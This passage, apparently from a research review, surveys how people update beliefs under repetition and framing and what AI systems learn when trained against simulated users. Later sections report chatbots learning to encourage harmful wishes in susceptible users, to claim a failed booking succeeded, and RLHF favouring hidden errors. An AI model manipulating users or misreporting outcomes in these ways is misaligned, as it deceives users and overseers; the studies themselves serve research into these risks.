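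The best summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis by Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, which covers 182 studies and 31,184 participants. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, the average effect was 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical repeated statement seems truer than about 64% of new ones. The effect was about as large for false statements as for true ones, but it varied a lot with the circumstances:

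| Studies | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.37 |
| News headlines | 0.17 |
| Participants first read the statements passively | 0.47 |
| Participants rated their truth on first reading | 0.10 |
| A cue on first reading indicated that the statement was true | 0.70 |
| A cue on first reading indicated that it was false | −0.18 |

The last figure means that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones if they had learned that the repeated ones were false. The type of cue seemed to matter. Telling people after a delay that a statement was false had a strong effect, while simple labels left repeated statements about as credible as new ones. Each of these comparisons rests on only a few results. General warnings that some statements might be false made no significant difference.

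These figures are averages for groups of studies that also differ in other ways. Ye and colleagues estimated missing standard deviations for 136 of their 366 results, but the overall effect stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 when they used other methods to do this. Nearly all of the results come from experiments in which the same person rated both repeated and new statements. Only five compared separate groups, which is too few to show whether repetition works as well when people see no new statements for comparison.

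Most experiments repeat a statement no more than three times. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed some statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions. The effect can still appear weeks or months later, according to experiments cited in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*.

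Recognising copies may offer less protection than it seems to, because repetition need not be word for word. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between exact repetitions and paraphrases. A chatbot can easily rephrase a claim many times, so a simulated user that detects copies by matching text would be easy to fool.

The illusory truth effect needs its own rule in a simulated user, because correlation neglect doesn't reproduce it. A user with correlation neglect treats copies of evidence as new evidence, but would ignore a repeated statement that had no evidential value. The effect sizes also can't serve directly as likelihood ratios, because they measure differences in ratings relative to how much ratings vary, not how far a repetition moves someone's probability.

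### Framing as a choice of prior

Repetition changes how much weight a message gets, whereas wording can change the belief with which the user starts. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, combine framing with Bayesian persuasion in two steps:

1. The sender chooses a frame, such as a slogan, before it knows the facts of the case. The frame sets the user's prior.
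2. The sender applies a disclosure policy, and the user updates from her new prior.

In the paper's main example, a clothing brand uses one slogan for a whole product line, then decides which products to discount. The slogan is a frame because it is the same for every product. The discounts are part of the disclosure policy because they depend on the product, so customers can learn about a product from whether it is discounted.

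In the shopping case, suppose that 30% of products are good but a well-chosen description leads the shopper to start by believing that 40% are. The assistant can then recommend two-thirds of bad products, and sales rise from 60% to 77%. She thinks she is breaking even but loses an average of about $17 per product. I. J. Good's guarantee applies only to her expected utility as calculated from her own prior, which no longer matches the real frequencies. If the description raises her starting belief to 50%, the assistant can recommend everything and make a sale every time.

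Wording has erratic effects when the disclosure policy is fixed. Under the assistant's original policy, a recommendation raises a shopper's confidence in a product from 30% to 50%. If a clumsy description lowers her starting confidence to 29%, a recommendation raises it to only 49%, and sales fall from 60% to zero. An assistant that adjusted its policy to the new prior would still sell 59% of the time.

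A tiny shift in the receiver's prior can also help the sender. In an example adapted from Dütting and colleagues, 33% of defendants are guilty, and an investigation incriminates all of them and half of the innocent. An incriminating result leaves the judge 49.6% sure of guilt, so she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's style of argument raises the judge's prior from 33% to 33.4%, she convicts about two-thirds of defendants.

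Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps occur for almost any preferences, as long as the policy is fixed and includes a message that could be sent whatever the truth is. They also show that finding the best frame for a fixed policy is computationally intractable in general. When the sender can choose both the policy and the frame, its best payoff changes smoothly with the user's prior, so a sender that slightly misjudges the effect of its wording loses little if it leaves some margin for error. Because of the jumps under a fixed policy, a tester who varied only a system's wording, and not what it disclosed, could see no effect or a very large one, depending on how close the user already was to changing her mind.

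A frame is the same whatever the truth is, so unlike correlated messages, it can't by itself lead the user to different false beliefs in different states.

### Searching for the best wording with language models

To use this model, a sender has to know which belief each wording produces. Dütting and colleagues used language models to estimate this. They invented an outdoor clothing brand that wants to attract fashion-conscious shoppers, who care about whether its products are stylish and, to a lesser degree, durable. Their program repeats the following steps:

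1. A language model writes a slogan and a product description.
2. A second model plays a typical shopper and estimates how likely the products are to be stylish or practical, and durable or not.
3. A third model scores how well the text fits the facts about the brand.
4. An ordinary algorithm calculates the best discount policy for a shopper with those beliefs, and the brand's resulting payoff.
5. The first model sees the results and tries again.

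The search started from text that the outdoor brand Patagonia uses, with the brand's name removed. Each wording's score was the brand's payoff multiplied by a score for factual soundness. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 found wording that scored higher than the original, and Claude, which made bolder changes, got the better result. Neither reached the score that would be possible if wording could produce any belief at all.

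Dütting and colleagues checked the second step by having 55 people read Patagonia's text and judge, for every pair of product types, which of two descriptions a target shopper would consider more likely. They turned these judgments into probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to these probabilities, and Claude's ranked the product types in the same order. The models' answers varied less than people's.

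This is weak evidence that language models can predict framing effects. The check used only one text, so it shows that a model can estimate what people conclude from a description, but not that it can estimate how much those conclusions change with the wording. Nobody tested the improved slogans on people. Instead, GPT-5.2 estimated their effects, and it had written some of the slogans itself, so the search may partly have found wording that works on GPT-5.2.

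### When repetition and wording are real evidence

A defender of the Bayesian user can reply that people are often right to respond to repetition and wording. If five friends recommend the same restaurant after reading the same review, their recommendations are not independent, but each friend found the review believable enough to pass on. A colleague who raises a concern three times probably takes it more seriously than one who mentions it once.

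Familiarity alone can be evidence that a statement is true. Hassan and Barber point out that fluency and truth often go together, so people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth. Suppose someone has already seen 50% of the true statements on some topic and 30% of the false ones. If a statement seems familiar but she can't remember where she saw it, the likelihood ratio is 5/3, and a Bayesian would raise her confidence from 50% to 62.5%. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this account. The illusory truth effect reversed after participants had learned to associate fluency with falsehood.

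The same goes for wording. If surgeons say "90% survive" rather than "10% die" to 80% of patients with a good outlook and 60% of the others, hearing "90% survive" has a likelihood ratio of 1.33 in favor of a good outlook. Dütting and colleagues mention a study by Ellingsen and colleagues in which people played the same game differently depending on whether it was called the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". The study's explanation is that names help people coordinate. A player who sees "Community Game" may reasonably expect others who see it to cooperate.

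Dütting and colleagues allow that the user in their model may be applying Bayes' rule to the wording, using a shared understanding of when speakers normally choose it. But their sender picks its slogan before it knows anything about the particular product, so the slogan carries no information about that product. A user who treats the slogan as informative is a naive Bayesian. The fact that wording is often informative doesn't protect her from the sender's trick, and may be why the trick works.

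Some findings are harder to explain as inference. According to Ye and colleagues, the illusory truth effect persists when people earn money for accuracy and when they know the relevant facts. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the effect among people whose beliefs should have made them resist the claims. A Bayesian who is unsure of her facts could still become slightly more confident in a repeated claim, so these findings don't rule out inference.

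### How an experiment can tell the two apart

The most direct way to separate framing from inference is to make the choice of wording or repetition uninformative and tell participants so. An experimenter can toss a coin to decide which wording each participant sees, or which statements to repeat, and explain this before showing them anything. The choice then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a Bayesian who understands and believes the explanation will ignore the choice. A second group sees the same materials without the explanation. If the wording moves the second group by 10 percentage points and the first by 6, about 4 points come from what people infer about the speaker and 6 from framing in the strict sense. The experimenter also has to check that participants understood and remembered the explanation, because otherwise the 6 points could still include some inference.

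Enke and Zimmermann's results nearly meet this standard. Both groups had the same underlying information, so extra information in the overlapping reports can't explain the gap between the groups. The gap also disappeared when the task was simple, which suggests participants were making a mistake rather than following a reasonable rule.

Another method is to vary the number of sources separately from the number of repetitions. For a Bayesian, five witnesses who each say something once are usually better evidence than one witness who says it five times. If only the number of repetitions matters, people are probably not treating the repetitions as evidence. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility independently of repetition of misinformation* applies this method to people given misleading details about an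 event after learning what happened. Repeating the details made them more influential in three of four comparisons, but attributing them to more sources added nothing beyond the repetition. This counts against the Bayesian explanation, at least for eyewitness memory. It is weaker evidence about beliefs in general, because a witness may come to remember a suggested detail without considering who suggested it.

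## Which kind of user do real people resemble?

Real people resemble several of the users described so far, and the mix depends on the task. When experimenters show people the disclosure policy, a minority respond much as an informed Bayesian user would, and most of the others ask for too much evidence or too little. When a chatbot argues for one side of a political issue, people on average move towards that side, which is hard to explain if they are informed Bayesians.

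### Guessing from urns

In *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, Tang and Ho (2021) turned Bayesian persuasion into a guessing game for 400 online workers. In each of 20 questions, a program picked one of two urns, X or Y, and drew a ball from it. The worker saw how likely each urn was to be picked, the mix of red and blue balls in both, and the colour of the drawn ball. She then guessed the urn and earned three cents if she was right. The mix of balls works like a disclosure policy, because it determines how often each urn produces a red ball. Tang and Ho played the sender, who wants the worker to guess X.

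Urn X had a 40% chance of being picked for about half the workers and a 20% chance for the rest. Tang and Ho filled the urns so that a Bayesian who saw a red ball would reach the same posteriors for X in both groups, from 20% to 90% in steps of ten points. For a posterior of 50%, for example, they made all the balls in X red, and made 67% of the balls in Y red for the first group and 25% for the second. In either group, a Bayesian who wants to win guesses X when the posterior is above 50% and Y when it is below.

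The share of workers who guessed X instead rose gradually with the posterior, along an S-shaped curve, and the two groups gave different answers at the same posterior. Tang and Ho therefore fitted a model in which the worker's belief is a weighted average of the Bayesian posterior and some reference belief, much like the conservative user's, and she then chooses noisily, by the quantal response formula. On data held back from the fitting, this model's squared error was 59% lower than the Bayesian model's in the group with the 20% prior and 66% lower in the other. Both models allowed for some workers who guess at random.

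The Bayesian model was easy to beat, since its predicted answers had to jump at 50% and it could adjust only the share of random guessers. The better fit also doesn't show how much is due to distorted beliefs and how much to noisy choice. The gap between the two groups is better evidence about beliefs, because workers with correct beliefs and noisy choices would have answered alike in both groups. At least some workers therefore didn't follow Bayes' rule.

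A sender should give such workers more information than it would give a Bayesian. The optimal policy for a Bayesian aims for a posterior of exactly 50% after a red ball. With a 40% prior, that policy produces a red ball 80% of the time, while a policy that aims for 60% produces one only 67% of the time. The more informative policy is better for the sender only if it makes workers at least a fifth more likely to guess X after a red ball. In Tang and Ho's data, the best target for the sender was between 60% and 70%, as their model predicted. This agrees with the theoretical result by Feng and colleagues that a sender reveals more to a noisier user. Tang and Ho plot the sender's gain but don't state its size. They calculated it from the answers they already had and did not test the improved policy on new workers.

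### Persuaders with a motive

The workers saw only urns and balls, so the task tested their updating more than their suspicion. Fréchette and colleagues tested their theory of partly committed senders on 384 students at New York University, who knew that the sender had something to gain. A program drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, while the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Before learning the colour, the sender chose a disclosure policy, which the receiver could see. Depending on the session, this policy determined the message 100%, 80% or 20% of the time. Otherwise, the sender could secretly change the message after seeing the ball. The students played 25 rounds with random partners.

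Receivers took the sender's commitment into account. When the policy always applied, they guessed red much more often after messages that were good evidence of red under the policy. When the policy applied only 20% of the time, they largely ignored it, as they should. So people can allow for selection, at least roughly, if someone tells them the policy and how often it applies.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"*, look more closely at receivers, mainly in a simpler version of the experiment with 70 students, two possible messages and full commitment. Receivers guessed red 57% of the time when the posterior was above 50%, where a Bayesian always would, and 11% of the time when it was below, where a Bayesian never would. When the posterior was at least 50%, they guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" but only 38% of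 the time if it was "blue". This looks like framing, because the label adds no information once the receiver has worked out the posterior. Part of the gap could come from "red" messages carrying stronger evidence, but in the main experiment the label still had a small, significant effect at a given posterior.

Individuals were more consistent than these averages suggest. Most receivers behaved as if they had a personal threshold and guessed red whenever the posterior exceeded it. A single threshold explained every guess for 46% of receivers and more than 80% of guesses for 89%. A quarter of receivers, only about nine of the roughly 35 in this version, had thresholds within five percentage points of a Bayesian's, and a third were within ten. The rest were either sceptical, needing more evidence than a Bayesian, or gullible, needing less. The direction of the errors also depended on the sender.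 When the policy applied only 20% of the time, all the receivers who didn't fit the Bayesian benchmark were gullible.

These thresholds suggest another explanation for Tang and Ho's S-shaped curve. If a third of shoppers buy at 40% confidence, a third at 50% and a third at 70%, the share who buy rises gradually with confidence even though nobody chooses noisily. Across all versions of Fréchette and colleagues' experiment, a fixed threshold predicted the guesses of about 83% of receivers better than assuming that they guess red with a probability equal to the posterior. A crowd of consistent users with different thresholds can therefore behave, on average, like a single noisy user. But a sender gains more from learning about individuals in the crowd, because it can then give each one just enough evidence to be persuaded.

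For a sender who can't tell receivers apart, the best policy was again more informative than the one for Bayesians. The estimates by Fréchette and colleagues imply that the sender should report about 63% of blue balls truthfully instead of 50%. A Bayesian who received a "red" message would then be 57% sure that the ball was red. Revealing everything would earn the sender less, and revealing nothing would earn the least.

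### Comparing movement with uncertainty

In both experiments, the researchers could calculate what a Bayesian would believe. This is rarely possible outside a laboratory, because nobody knows how probable each piece of news was. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, propose a test that needs only the probabilities a person states over time. It uses two quantities:

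- Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is her current probability. It is 0.25 at 50% and zero when she is certain.
- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability.

For a Bayesian, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty. Suppose her probability changes from p to p′. A little algebra gives:

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − p′)

A Bayesian expects her next belief to equal her current one on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. A person's beliefs therefore move too much if she keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain, and too little if they barely change as she becomes certain.

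The shoppers from earlier sections show how the test works. A shopper who starts at 30% has an uncertainty of 0.21. If she eventually learns whether the product is good, her uncertainty falls to zero, so her movement should average 0.21. When each shopper receives the policy that works best on her, the averages are:

| Shopper | Average movement until she learns the truth |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.21 |
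| Conservative, half her weight on the prior | 0.15 |
| Base-rate neglect, α = 0.5 | 0.24 |

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and 64% of forecasters moved too much. The tendency seems to be a stable trait. Among people who made many forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Careless reporting is an unlikely explanation, since it would have to add errors with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points to beliefs near 50%. By contrast, prices in a large sports betting market moved only about 1% too much once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades.

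The forecasters' excess movement is evidence against a Bayesian user with an accurate picture of the world. It fits base-rate neglect and overreaction to news, but it also fits a naive Bayesian. The naive laptop shopper starts at 20% and doesn't know that the assistant filters its reviews. If she later learns the truth, her movement averages 0.25, although her initial uncertainty is only 0.16. She applies Bayes' rule correctly but fails the test because she is wrong about how probable the messages are.

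A user can also fail the test despite being well calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who forgets everything except the latest piece of news can be perfectly calibrated, yet her beliefs would swing back and forth forever. A tester who checked only a simulated user's calibration could therefore miss severe base-rate neglect.

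### What makes chatbots persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on persuasion by AI. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which the researchers instructed to argue for a position from a politically balanced set of 707. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

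The conversations raised agreement by 9.4 percentage points on average across conditions, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would raise agreement by 15.9 points overall. These features differed greatly in importance:

| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
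| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Generating at least 12 replies each turn and sending the one that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Instructions based on psychological techniques worked less well than the instruction to use facts. Two of them, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions, and for 75% among models that large developers had trained for conversation. But the researchers didn't vary the number of claims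 on its own. An instruction to use evidence may also change a model's tone or the quality of its arguments, so these percentages don't measure how much of the persuasion the facts caused.

Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as the models became more persuasive. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

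The false claims don't seem to be why these chatbots persuaded more. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it didn't become significantly more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, they found no sign that those with more inaccuracies were more persuasive. An AI system that benefits from making many claims may therefore mislead people as a side effect.

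Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could become more persuasive than even the best human persuaders because it can produce facts quickly, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that it beats experts. Opinions about candidates may be harder to change than opinions about policies. In a study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Bailey and Torres, in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025), the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. A Bayesian would also move less on a question she already had a lot of information about, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this is the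 reason.

### Which users do facts persuade?

Facts could persuade informed Bayesians, naive Bayesians, users with correlation neglect and users who adopt whichever account fits best. The finding that chatbots persuade with facts therefore does little to show which of these users real people resemble.

The average shift is more informative. Agreement with the chatbot's side rose by 9.4 points on average, and the positions it argued for came from both sides of politics. If agreement measured the probability that a position is right, informed Bayesians with accurate priors would not move towards the chatbot's side on average, because arguments weaker than they expected would offset the good ones.

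This counts against the informed Bayesian model, but there are ways to defend it. A rating of agreement may not behave like a probability. Participants may also have underestimated how many facts a chatbot can find for almost any position, which would make them partly naive about its disclosure policy. Politeness towards the chatbot probably explains at most some of the shift, because 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later. The rest faded, which suggests that people forgot some of what they had heard or met opposing arguments.

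The results of Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle also fit the naive model better than the informed one. But the naive model can't easily explain why people are drawn to hopeful accounts, or why repetition makes a claim seem truer even to people who know the facts.

The coin-toss method for separating framing from inference could also help here. If participants learned that a coin toss had decided which side the chatbot would take, those who reason like naive Bayesians would start to discount one-sided evidence, while a long list of claims would impress some others as much as before.

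### Hidden incentives and individual differences

In everyday conversations, unlike political debates, people ask a chatbot for help and don't expect it to have an agenda. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for advice on matters such as loneliness, investing and privacy. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden harmful incentive, such as making the user emotionally dependent or steering her towards paid products. Others had a hidden benign incentive, such as encouraging independence or pointing out cheaper options, and some had no hidden incentive. Some versions also received a profile of the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement, such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes", from 0 to 100.

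The average rating rose by only 3.3 points and the median change was close to zero, but the standard deviation of the changes was about 22 points, so some people's ratings changed a great deal. The 3.3-point average is not an estimate of the effect of a harmful incentive, because it combines all versions of the chatbot, and harmful and benign incentives may push beliefs in opposite directions. The spread exaggerates how much people differ in susceptibility, because people may rate the same statement differently a second time without having changed their minds.

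This variation doesn't rule out Bayesian users, who would also respond differently if they had different priors or knew different things about the chatbot. But it means a simulated user who always moves by the average amount would be a poor model of almost everyone. If a few people move a long way, a test that reports only the average could miss serious harm to them.

It was also hard to tell from the conversations whose ratings would change. Shen and colleagues tried four existing methods of detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, and only a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was correlated significantly with the size of the change, at just 0.14. Language models did better when asked directly to predict a participant's final rating. Their predicted changes had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual changes, accounting for about 15% to 21% of the variation. Even so,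 GPT-4o's typical error was about 20 points, hardly better than the 22 points from assuming that everyone changed by the average amount. Adding participants' demographics and personality scores didn't consistently help.

The models' average predictions also erred in opposite directions. The real average change was 3.3 points. Without personal information, GPT-4o predicted 2.0 and Llama-3.1-70B predicted 6.1. Predicting a person's answer is a different task from playing that person in a conversation. But if the errors carry over, a tester who used GPT-4o to play the users would underestimate how much a chatbot sways people, and one who used Llama would overestimate it.

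## What does an AI system learn when it is trained against each kind of user?

Training against a simulated user can teach an AI system only tactics that change how the user responds. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different behaviours and receives a score for each, and training makes the behaviours that score above average more frequent. If two behaviours always earn the same score, training does not favour one over the other.

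### Which tactics earn a reward

Suppose a shopping assistant gets a reward of 1 for each sale, and shows a favourable report sometimes once and sometimes five times under different names. In the earlier example, a shopper with correlation neglect bought after seeing five copies but not after seeing one. Only five copies get the reward, so training makes the assistant show five copies more and more often. A Bayesian shopper who recognises the copies doesn't buy in either case, so the assistant gets no reward for either behaviour. Wording that she knows to be uninformative doesn't get a reward either.

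A Bayesian shopper doesn't reward repetition, but doesn't penalize it either. If the assistant already repeats itself before this training, perhaps because it learned to write from advertisements, the shopper's responses won't remove the habit. Removing it would take a penalty for repetition, such as one for long messages.

Whether a system learns a rewarded tactic also depends on the training method. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise the system's score, "revealed" if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the system adopts it. The simulated user determines which incentives are present, but the system can discover only those that the training method reveals.

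### Recommenders whose users have changeable tastes

Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a simulated news site. Whenever the recommender puts an article at the top, the user's interest in its topic grows, and users who like what they see visit more often. The recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks, so it can raise its score either by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable.

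Ordinary training adjusted each prediction for immediate accuracy and ignored its effect on later users. Population-based training ran 20 recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A recommender that had made its audience more predictable was more likely to be among the best. Over 20 paired runs, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also shifted users' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, it caused more shift only when accuracy was above 60%.

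Krueger and colleagues stress that the users in this simulation are built to drift somewhat under any recommender. Only the extra drift under population-based training is therefore evidence of what the system learned.

The 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes move towards whatever they expect the recommender to satisfy. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users whose tastes are near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, which makes them more profitable. The table gives scores for what users consumed, judged by three sets of tastes: those they had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under a random recommender.

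| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with all three scores in its reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender earned 31% more engagement than the short-run one, but what its users consumed had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. Adding the other two scores to the reward mostly removed the problem but reduced engagement somewhat.

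These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. In practice a company would have only records of past behaviour, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model of the users from such records and used it as a stand-in. The recommender trained on the stand-in without a penalty had a total score of 7.17 when evaluated with the stand-in, but only 3.36 with the original users. The stand-in still correctly ranked the penalised recommender higher. A tester who evaluates a system on the same user model that trained it may therefore get the ranking right but badly underestimate the harm.

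Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that a long-run recommender would act on its incentive. Their result shows that a recommender can learn this strategy in training when it is rewarded, but it doesn't measure how often the strategy would be rewarded with real users.

### Chatbots whose users reward bad advice

Later studies used chatbots instead of recommenders. Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developers had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When every user rewarded validation, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage violence, theft and drug use in therapy-like conversations.

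In the most informative experiment, some users gave good ratings to a chatbot that endorsed their harmful wishes, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were of the first kind, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while still advising the others properly. The chatbot therefore exploited a weakness that Williams and colleagues had built into some of the users, but it learned for itself how to recognise those users.

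Blocking one rewarded tactic sometimes led the chatbot to learn another. In one setting, the user asks the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool fails without her seeing it. She tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions an error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling.

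### Raters who see only part of what happened

The customer with the failed booking can reason well and still reward a lie. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare an AI system's outputs and the system trains on a model of their preferences. In the paper's theory, the rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the output with the higher expected value under that belief.

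In an example adapted from theirs, an assistant can install a software package for a user. Success is worth 10 to her, and skipping the installation is worth 0. A failure is worth −4 if the assistant reports it and −6 if the assistant hides it, because a hidden failure is harder to fix. Half the attempts succeed. The rater sees a log that shows a success, an error or neither. Before reading it, she considers three behaviours equally likely: skipping the installation, trying openly, and trying while hiding any error.

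If the log is silent, the assistant either skipped the installation (prior probability 1/3) or hid a failure (prior probability 1/6). By Bayes' rule, the chance that it hid a failure is one in three, so the user values a silent log at −2.

| Assistant's behaviour | True average value | Rater's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −2 |
| Tries openly | 3 | 3 |
| Tries and hides errors | 2 | 4 |

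When the three behaviours are equally common, her scores average 5/3, which matches the true average because she underrates skipping by 2 and overrates hiding by 2. But training moves the assistant towards hiding, because she gives it the highest score.

If she knew that the assistant always hid its errors, she would value a silent log at −6, so hiding would score 2, below the 3 for trying openly. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between scores and true values disappears if the rater is an ideal Bayesian who knows the exact policy, an assumption they consider unrealistic. In this example, updating holds but known selection fails.

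Training no longer favours hiding failures once the rater thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that silence hides a failure. In Lang and colleagues' version, the trained system switched behaviour at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. However, suspicion can cause a different problem. In their second example, a successful installation is silent by default, and the assistant can produce a long log that the user would rather not read. If the rater distrusts silence, training favours the long log, so she knows what happened but the user is worse off.

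Lang and colleagues call the first problem "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification", and prove that at least one of them must occur whenever training on the ratings leads away from the best policy. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and rests on an identity:

average score = true value + average overrating − average underrating

The policy that training selects scores higher than the best policy but has a lower true value, so it must involve more overrating or less underrating than the best policy does.

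A developer who knows what raters believe can correct for those beliefs in training. In four small tests, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that allowed for the rater's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the developer can't learn from comparisons how much the rater minds that setting.

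Real raters' beliefs also influence their ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing what people believed about a system's abilities changed which of its behaviours they preferred. Raters may also mispredict how advice will turn out, so *RLHS* (2025) collects their feedback after simulating the advice's consequences.

### Persuaders trained on near-Bayesian users

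Some researchers have used language models as rough stand-ins for Bayesian users. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) had one model argue for a claim while another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7. The persuader's reward was the rise in this rating. Without special training, DeepSeek-R1 raised the rating by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 over three rounds. Cheng and You then trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with this reward, and its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38.

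An informed Bayesian user with an accurate prior would limit these gains. Her expected position on the scale can't change on average, whatever the persuader says. If she reports the nearest whole number, rounding can take off at most half a point before the conversation and add at most half a point after it, so the average gain can't exceed one point. DeepSeek-R1's gain of 1.27 points is above this limit, so Llama-3.1-8B was not such a user. Other models were even less like this user. When Mistral-7B played the user, a single message from DeepSeek-R1 raised the rating by 1.48 points.

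Cheng and You acknowledge that their users are not fully rational, but argue that the trained persuader learned more than the quirks of one model. With one of their two training methods, the persuader's three-round gain also rose from 1.34 to 1.67 points against Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 against Qwen2.5-7B, neither of which it was trained against. This is reasonable evidence of a general skill, although different language models may share some weaknesses.

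*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* also used language models as users, and told some of them how Bayesian persuasion works. When both sides had the relevant payoffs, users accepted DeepSeek-V3.1's proposals 98% of the time if it stated a disclosure policy and worked through the Bayesian calculation, and 83% of the time if it made the same case in everyday language. They accepted 58% of the time when it made a plain appeal, and 56% when it used emotional appeals and other rhetoric.

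Smaller models then learned by imitating about 1,700 of DeepSeek-V3.1's successful conversations for each set-up. The success rate of the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, rose from 51% to 95% when it used calculations. To find out why calculations work, the researchers tested three versions on users who knew about Bayesian persuasion. Correct calculations succeeded 80% of the time, incorrect ones 56%, and correctly formatted but irrelevant ones 75%. The users clearly noticed some errors, but a Bayesian would give irrelevant arithmetic no weight. Selecting successful conversations with such users as training data would keep irrelevant arithmetic almost as often as sound reasoning.

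### Learning what a Bayesian user believes

A sender can also learn a great deal from users who really are Bayesian. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies a sender who doesn't know the user's prior and sees only her choices. Suppose the shopping assistant recommends every good product and half of the bad ones. A shopper who buys when she is at least 50% confident that a product is good will follow the recommendation only if her prior is at least 33%. If she refuses, the assistant can recommend every good product and only a third of the bad ones, which will persuade her if her prior is at least 25%. If she now buys, her prior is between 25% and 33%, and further trials can narrow the range.

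A shopper who expects to return might refuse on purpose so that the assistant will offer her better information later. Li and Lin's method waits before acting on her choices. Because she cares less about the distant future than the present, a long enough delay makes refusing on purpose unattractive unless she gives up very little by doing it. The method also adds a safety margin to its policy, because a policy designed for a slightly wrong prior might persuade nobody.

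The usual measure of such a method is regret, the total payoff it loses compared with a sender who knew the missing information from the start. Over T rounds, Li and Lin's method has a regret of at most a constant times log²T. Methods that estimate probabilities from observed frequencies have a regret of at least about √T, and they wouldn't work here if the user's prior differs from the true frequencies.

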